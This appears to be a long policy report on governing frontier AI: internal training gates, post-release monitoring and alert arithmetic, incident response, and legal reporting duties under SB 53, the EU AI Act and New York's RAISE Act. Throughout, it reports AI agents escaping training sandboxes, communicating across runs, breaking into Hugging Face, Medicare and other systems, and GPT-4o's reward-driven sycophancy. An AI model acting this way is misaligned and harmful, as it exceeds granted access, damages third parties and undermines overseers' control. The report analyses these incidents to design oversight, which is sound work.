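The September escape led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed on 1 October and barred internet access for frontier training. The article dates the escape to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits an 11-day stop. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations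 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

In late September, during this stop, OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases before frontier training continues. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure this would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. The proposal also addresses part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases when the model is finished.

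For Heron's training run, the case might rest on three claims:

- the agents cannot reach the internet;
- agents in separate runs cannot communicate;
- if either claim fails, staff will know in time to stop the run.

Next to each claim, the company would write the observation that would prove it false. At OpenAI, the events of 26 May would have contradicted the first two claims that same day. The engineers who saw the traffic did not understand its wider significance, but with such a list they would only have needed to notice that one of the company's grounds for running the experiment was no longer true, and report it to the person who had approved the run.

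A training run also changes the model, so a case that was sound in the first week may not be in the fifth. Probing rose during OpenAI's own training run, for example. The company would have to reopen the case at fixed points and decide beforehand how large an increase in probing would stop the run. In its technical report, OpenAI promises thresholds of this kind, which would separate problems that need immediate containment from those it can fix later in the run or before the next one.

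OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages, and the one before internal use matters because the protections change at that point. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on the sandbox and the monitors because it isn't yet sure how the model will behave. When staff use the model for practical work, they give it access to real systems, so more depends on the model behaving well. A good result in the sandbox is therefore only partial evidence for approving internal use.

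### Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed training run

Under the plan that Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. Scripps News describes this as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds and improves its successors without human intervention.

Fourteen days is short given how slowly the Hugging Face incident came to light. A 14-day watch starting with the first message-board note on 12 May would have ended on 26 May, around the time anyone at OpenAI noticed something odd. A 60-day watch would have ended on 11 July, after the June alert and the outage, and a 90-day watch would have covered the whole incident, ending on 10 August. But OpenAI let the run continue even after the June alert, so a longer watch would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate what staff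 were seeing.

A long wait also slows research much more than a short one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers go without the newest model for about a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, they may start using each model only when its successor is ready, so they are always one generation behind. With a 90-day wait, they are one and a half generations behind. A company could hardly accept that delay if its rivals did not, which is the best argument for requiring a wait of this length by law. Amodei has called for legal measures against recursive self-improvement, and for compulsory risk assessments that cover models used internally.

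Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January puts a gate even earlier, before the next model exists. Amodei described the delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. As with the release pause, outsiders would need to know what progress would satisfy the company.

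### Objections to stricter internal gates

Safety researchers need early access to dangerous models too. They can't study how a model deceives its monitors without running it. When OpenAI halted its research workloads, safety projects also had to wait. OpenAI also argues that limited internal use reveals failures that no fixed set of tests would, and its long-horizon model is a good example. These are strong reasons against a long ban on all internal use, but not against approving uses separately. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, and Heron's company could let six researchers study the model in a sandbox while its thousand engineers wait.

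Secrecy is harder to deal with. A developer doesn't want competitors to learn what an unreleased model can do or how it was trained, and attackers could use a detailed account of its defences. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to print only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. But people outside the company bear some of the risk of internal use without having agreed to it, as Hugging Face did even though it was not testing OpenAI's model. KTVU also reports that in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. A company can tell the affected organisations about an incident, and disclose it publicly, without describing the model's design.

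Outsiders also have trouble verifying these rules. Customers can test a released model, but nobody outside OpenAI can see whether staff paused a training run after 30 minutes. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, required by law if companies won't grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has made a similar request. It wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests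 narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

The 30-minute rule would be much easier to check. Heron's company could keep a log of every high-priority alert, recording when it went out, when staff paused the activity or cleared the alert, why they did so, and who approved any restart. An embedded evaluator could compare a sample of entries with the system's own records in a few days, without learning anything about how the company trains its models.

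## Monitoring a model after release and withdrawing it

Before release, Heron's company monitors runs that its own staff started. After release, people outside the company use the model, and they will ask for things that no tester thought of. For some risks, monitoring this use is the main safeguard. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that monitoring released models may work better than testing them beforehand against harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns.

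### Five signals and who acts on them

Heron's company could divide the work as follows. The assignments are invented, but OpenAI lists similar sources of warning in its framework.

| Signal | Who gets it first | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| A filter flags a request or an answer | Software, which acts at once | Block the reply |
| Several accounts behave alike | Misuse investigators | Suspend the accounts and warn other companies |
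| A user complains or appeals | Support staff | Restore an account, or alert the safety officer on call |
| A researcher, journalist or regulator reports a fault | The safety officer on call | Switch off a feature or narrow who can use it |
| The model behaves differently after an update | The team that released the update | Change its standing instructions, or go back to the previous version |

Some companies will want to reserve the last two powers for executives, because using them affects every customer. But then a dangerous feature could stay on overnight while staff try to reach an executive.

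Filters usually check one exchange at a time, so they can miss a campaign in which each exchange looks harmless. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, whose users asked ChatGPT for comments and images blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Any one of these requests could have come from a worried householder, but the accounts looked suspicious as a group. Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and uploaded a work report about building social media accounts that would escape detection. OpenAI banned the accounts and found that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention.

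Other companies can also see things the developer can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp started OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose customers have one million conversations with Heron in a day, and ten of them are harmful. The filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

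True alerts: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

False alerts: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1 alert in 100 is real, even though the filter is very accurate, because harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones. The company can reasonably block a reply on such an alert, since this would cause only a thousand undeserved refusals in a million conversations. If it suspended the account each time, it would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

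So people have to check the alerts before anyone loses an account. At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts a day take 168 hours to check, which requires seven reviewers on duty around the clock. With exactly seven, a queue would form whenever alerts arrived a little faster than usual, and a real case could wait behind dozens of false ones.

A second stage helps a great deal. For example, a slower model could read each flagged conversation in full, passing on 95 per cent of the real cases and dismissing 95 per cent of the false ones.

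| | Alerts for people to read, per day | Real cases among them | Review time per day | Harmful conversations missed in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1,010 | 9.9 | 168 hours | 1 of 100 |
| Filter and second model | 59 | 9.4 | 10 hours | 6 of 100 |

One reviewer on duty around the clock would now be busy about 40 per cent of the time and could open most alerts within minutes. However, the company misses six times as many harmful conversations. It should therefore have people read a random sample of what the second model dismisses, or it won't notice if that rises to twenty times as many.

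Repeated alerts are better grounds for a suspension than a single alert. If false alerts were random, only about 15 in 100,000 innocent users would get three or more in a hundred conversations. But they aren't random, because some innocent users, such as virologists, may set off the same filter every week. It would help if Heron's company registered such users in advance.

### What the published figures reveal about wrongful bans

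Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). This more than sixteenfold increase doesn't show that misuse grew as fast. Anthropic may have got better at detecting misuse, and its newer page lists more grounds for a ban, including breaches of its policy on supported regions. The page doesn't break the total down by reason.

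In the same half-year, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, about 4 per cent succeeded, or 1,500 of 36,000 (Anthropic, 2025).

These numbers suggest that roughly 42,000 to 1.2 million bans were wrong. The lower figure counts only reversals, which are 0.4 per cent of all bans, and is probably too low because some innocent users will have left without appealing. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, the total would be about 1.2 million, but this is probably too high because a scammer with fifty accounts has little reason to contest the bans.

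OpenAI publishes individual cases instead of totals, though *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. One network can include many accounts, so this count is not comparable with Anthropic's figure. Neither figure measures the misuse that the company failed to find.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

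OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), including those on behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company looked at ratings and usage from a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

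The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's unease. It launched the update because users in the trial liked the model, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

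The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn and which flattery is likely to attract. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The last user lost the update about five days after the first user received it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

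The main cause given in that first explanation was too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticised the explanation as thin, but compared the longer account to a good postmortem, the analysis engineers write after a service fails.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
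- Sycophancy tests became part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The first change matters most. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised only days earlier, would not have stopped this update, because flattery isn't one of the dangerous capabilities it covers. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, the kind of decision the company had failed to make here. But the account of the GPT-4o launch doesn't state who overruled the testers, or whether that person would have to explain such a decision in writing today.

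### Grok's image editing

X, Elon Musk's social network, was slower to restrict a far more harmful feature. On 29 December 2025 it began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Many used it to undress people in the images, including children, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the first eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center's estimates of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so because of sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The New York Times (2026) made a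 more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Sexualised images were so common in Grok's output that false alarms were hardly an obstacle to detecting the problem. On either estimate, they made up at least two in five of its images, whereas in Heron's example ten conversations in a million were harmful. An employee who looked at fifty random outputs on the first afternoon would have seen the problem. AI Forensics, an outside research group, did roughly this with posts from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

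*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so there may have been almost nobody to do such a check. Vergnolle also found that X never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports it had to write under European law. A company that hasn't assessed a feature before launch is unlikely to know what to watch for afterwards.

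On 5 January, Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, gave X four days to explain its protections. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Fewer people could then misuse the feature, and they were easier to identify, but subscribers could still do the same harm. X did not announce until 14 January that it had blocked the edits themselves. DW quotes its statement that Grok's account on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user.

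The block was incomplete. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images through an edit button, although X had restricted image editing to subscribers. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that the company added further limits to that app by October, and that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when told that those people hadn't consented. Anyone who withdraws a feature therefore needs to list every route to it and have each one tested after the withdrawal.

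Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately. In October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law over illegal images.

X arguably had the simpler technical task. It could have switched off a feature that was less than two weeks old, while OpenAI had to replace a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI was faster because its own staff were watching the update and acted on what they saw.

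### OpenAI's incident process

OpenAI keeps an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its Frontier Governance Framework summarises. Suppose a customer writes to Heron's support desk that a certain phrase makes the model answer questions about pathogens. Under a plan like OpenAI's, the case would go through five steps:

1. **Detection.** The company learns of the problem, here from a support ticket. It could also come from automated monitoring, an employee, a regulator, the press, or activity on another platform.
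2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether this is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.
3. **Investigation.** A response team establishes the cause, the scope and the impact. It finds that 40 accounts have used the phrase, reads what they received, and works out why the filter missed it.
4. **Response.** The team blocks the phrase and suspends the worst accounts, ideally before the investigation is complete. Engineers later retrain the filter, so that a slightly different phrase won't work either.
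5. **Retrospective.** Staff write down what they learned and which tasks remain open.

The team also checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

The summary sets no time limits for triage or containment and doesn't identify who may switch off a model during the investigation. Someone running such a process would need both, though the full plan may cover them. OpenAI also writes that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed", which is too weak for serious cases because a team under pressure will usually treat the next launch as more urgent. After the GPT-4o episode, the review produced the most useful changes. Heron's company could require a retrospective for near misses and for any incident above a fixed severity.

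### When an approval lapses

An incident may show that the company approved the model on a false assumption. Heron's company assumed that at most 1 per cent of attempts would get past the filters. If investigators find in June that the rate is 3 per cent, the chief executive accepted a wrong estimate of residual risk. The company should then repair the filter, and the Safety Advisory Group should look at the case again.

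OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its models under the EU AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risks, it will reassess them and update its report on the model as appropriate. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run a lighter set of tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

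The framework doesn't specify what happens to the model during the reassessment, so it could stay on sale unchanged for weeks while staff decide whether it should be. A better default would be to return the model to the last form of release that the company can still justify, which for Heron means selling only to vetted customers.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report, even if nothing has gone wrong. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice. The first exception doesn't account for attackers, who may have learned a lot in six months about a model that hasn't changed. The second avoids duplicate work, but customers may keep using the old model,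 and the new one may not arrive, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Sometimes a company has to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to its own monitoring. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) shows that in June 2026 Anthropic complied with the US government's order on foreign nationals by the next day, but only by cutting off all users. A company that can already sort its users by country, identity check and type of use has more options than keeping a model available to everyone or shutting it off completely.

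### Users the developer cannot watch

Some business customers, such as hospitals, insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer deletes their requests and the answers as soon as it has served them. A filter can still block a reply as it is generated, but investigators can't search past conversations for patterns or find out what a suspect received. One compromise is to record the time, account and category of each alert, but not the text. Investigators could then see that an account had triggered thirty alerts about pathogens, but not whether they came from a terrorist or from staff on an infectious disease ward.

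Ordinary users also have a claim to privacy. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In the base-rate example, reviewers who check every alert from the filter read a thousand innocent conversations a day to find ten harmful ones. With the second model they read fifty, so the extra stage protects privacy and saves time.

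Customers may also reach a model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's detection of child abuse images led to most of the 15,079 reports it made to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic describes this detection as covering its "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself. When a cloud provider handles the traffic, each company may assume the other is monitoring it, so their contract needs to state who runs the filters, who reads the alerts and who may suspend a customer.

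A developer that sees all its own traffic may still miss part of a malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work. One model might write the messages and another the code that posts them, and neither developer would see much to worry about.

With open weights, the developer has no traffic to monitor. OpenAI noted in its June report that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise open-weight models that the operators run themselves, and an operator banned from ChatGPT can switch to one the same day. Of the five signals in the table, the developer would still get reports from users and outsiders, but it could do little in response beyond publishing a warning or a safer version, which people intent on misuse would ignore. A Safeguards Report for an open-weight release should therefore give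 no credit for monitoring, and the case for release has to hold without it.

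## Meeting legal duties to publish, report and be audited

By law, Heron's company will have to report some serious incidents to the authorities. California and the EU now also require several documents that used to be voluntary, including the safety framework and the report on each new model. But none of the laws described here requires a licence before release, so a company that files every document on time can still launch a model that its own reviewers opposed.

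### Duties, deadlines and penalties

The table covers the main duties under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the EU AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In California, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer is "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and sets no minimum revenue.

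| Duty | Who is covered | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Since 1 January 2026; yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | The public | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | At or before release | The public | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
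| SB 53: report a critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
| SB 53: summarise the risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
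| SB 53: anonymous reporting channel for staff | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly updates to directors | The company's officers and directors | Court order and the employee's legal costs |
| EU: model report | Providers of models with systemic risk | When the model goes on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
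| EU: report a serious incident | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act: report a critical safety incident | Large frontier developers | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

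If Heron's company has annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is about half an hour's revenue in California and $600 million in the EU. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026, although critics have alleged breaches of SB 53.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law concerns catastrophic risk, which Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* summarises as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for much larger harms, so a company could carefully follow a similar policy and still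 miss a risk that counts as catastrophic in California.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it has incorporated national and international standards and industry best practice. It also makes it a violation for the developer to break its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that a company could previously drop without consequence, but it also gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

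The transparency report contains basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe any third-party involvement. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that all of this can go into a system card, so Heron's company would not need a second document. But it would need to finish the system card by launch day, because the report is due before or at the same time as deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

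An incident report can be short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services receives these reports and must summarise them annually, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

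The summaries of internal risk are also confidential. For a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release, such a summary may be the only document any official is entitled to. It covers assessments the company has made, so it can include a risk only if the company looked for it.

SB 53 also partly closes a gap in the companies' own reporting channels, which mostly deal with broken rules and not with dangers that break no rule. The law protects staff who report either a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer would probably have to rely on California's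 general whistleblower law.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

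A signatory gives the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the signatory's assessment of the model's systemic risks and the reasons for accepting them. The report is due when the model goes on the market, but a signatory that acts in good faith and supplies an interim version may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. So customers can already be using the model when the AI Office receives the full argument for releasing it.

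The Code also requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing how the company manages it, owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance through independent checks. Assigning these roles would settle several questions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies leave open, such as who has to act when a safeguard stops working.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, even on the first day of sale. But a company can launch without waiting for the Commission, which would have to find the problem and justify an order to stop the release.

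### New York, Illinois and the market for auditors

New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the final version follows California's SB 53 closely. The main difference for an incident team is that New York requires reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, so a company that sells in both states will probably work to New York's deadline. Developers have also had to register with New York since November 2026, but registration doesn't involve approval of their models.

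Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California only requires a company to disclose what checks third parties did, and the company could truthfully report that they did none. A yearly audit can't review each release in time to affect it. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, a pace that would mean roughly 30 releases between audits. An auditor would do better to pick a few decisions and check whether the reviewers had the evidence in time and whether anyone answered their objections.

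A company that must be audited needs a competent, independent auditor, but there is no settled way to recognise one. Two Californian bills address this. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September 2026, after they had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. Announcing the endorsements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills it was now backing, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The company would still prefer federal rules, partly because assessors need access to very sensitive information.

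### How OpenAI maps one process onto two laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of a longer safety and security framework in the EU. OpenAI also uses the same assessment of a model as a "Transparency Report" in California and a "Safety and Security Model Report" in the EU, and publishes details in the system card.

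OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. The published framework names these two companies and a board but no individual risk owners, so a regulator can tell which company to contact but not who owns the cyber risk of a particular model. The longer European document may name those owners.

Three routines keep the paperwork up to date:

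- At least once every 12 months, OpenAI assesses whether the framework is still adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, it draws up a plan to put this right.
- Every six months, it decides whether the model reports on its most capable models need updating.
- When it makes a material change to the framework, it presents the change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publishes its reasons within 30 days.

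OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework and decides which are required. That makes sense for a compliance document, but lawyers may not notice that a test has become too easy. Safety staff, including the Safety Advisory Group and the heads of safety systems and preparedness, can also propose updates.

OpenAI first applies its own broad definition of an incident, then analyses whether the law requires a report. This order is good because staff can contain the problem before anyone has worked out which statute applies, but the legal analysis may start too late. A company with a 72-hour deadline should probably have a lawyer join the response on the first day.

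OpenAI's framework gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example in its definition of systemic risk, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI's definition isn't limited to that example. But if its staff used 50 deaths as a cut-off, they could overlook an attack that injured hundreds of people and killed few.

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework, which covers its own, sometimes stricter, practice, separate from the document it wrote to comply with the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic similarly wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company may hesitate to publish an ambitious goal if missing it could lead to a fine. Either way, a company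 that breaks its more demanding policy may not have broken the law. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because its legal document refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. If the chief executive ignored Appendix B, lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had violated the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

### The Medicare incident as a timetable

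On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was informed on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Every deadline in the Californian and European rules runs from when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of its model's involvement, so none would have started running in June or July. The deadlines depend on the exact day in August. The table shows them for periods starting on the first and last days of the month, assuming that OpenAI recognised the incident for what it was on the day it learned of it.

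| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, critical safety incident (not yet in force) | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| EU Code, serious harm to property or to rights under EU law | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

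A report on 10 September would have missed the five-day and 72-hour deadlines whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the incident. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of it on 26 August or later.

California's reporting deadline probably would not have applied. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and opening files on a health portal is none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report the incident if the agent hid what it was doing from the company's monitors, but probably not if it only went somewhere it shouldn't have and left a plain record.

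It is less clear whether the European rules apply. The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An agent opening non-public files on a government system could well count as one, though someone would have to judge whether the breach was serious. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, so it might not cover a research model used only inside OpenAI. The deadline for infringements of fundamental rights is less likely to apply, because it concerns obligations under EU law and the portal was Australian.

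Even if all four reporting deadlines had been triggered, none of the reports would have gone to the Australian government, which ran the portal and needed to know what the agent had opened. California's reports go to an office in Sacramento, and the EU's go to Brussels.

OpenAI proposed a rule for this situation on 9 September, the day before the government was told. As Lehane describes it, a company would have to give an organisation prompt written notice if, during development or evaluation, the company's model got around the organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accessed its protected systems or confidential information. This would be a considerable improvement, but the rule needs a specific deadline in place of "prompt". The duty would also apply only if the agent had got around a control, so an agent that guessed the address of a badly protected file could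 read just as much without the company having to report it.

Heron's company can fix most of this without waiting for a legislature. It could promise to notify any affected organisation within 72 hours of linking one of its agents to unauthorised access, and separately track the time from when a monitor first records the event. It would then know how many days passed before anyone understood the record, a delay the legal deadlines don't count.

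### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures, including the early testing scheme in the June 2026 executive order. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, contains four commitments:

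1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

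These steps are sensible, and the last matters most because directors would hear from the auditor as well as from management. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings or to delay a release while a problem remains. The signatories did acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

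*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that task force members and the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

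Two months after the signing, the visible result was a timetable. The dates are still useful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. Some companies will change more than others. Anthropic already had METR's researchers in its offices and OpenAI already had a board safety committee, while Nvidia's published policy had no capability thresholds a year earlier.

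Although the accord is voluntary, it may acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that commitments like these can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If Heron injured someone and the company had no outside auditor, the victim's lawyer could ask why it lacked one when six competitors had accepted having one as normal.

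### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

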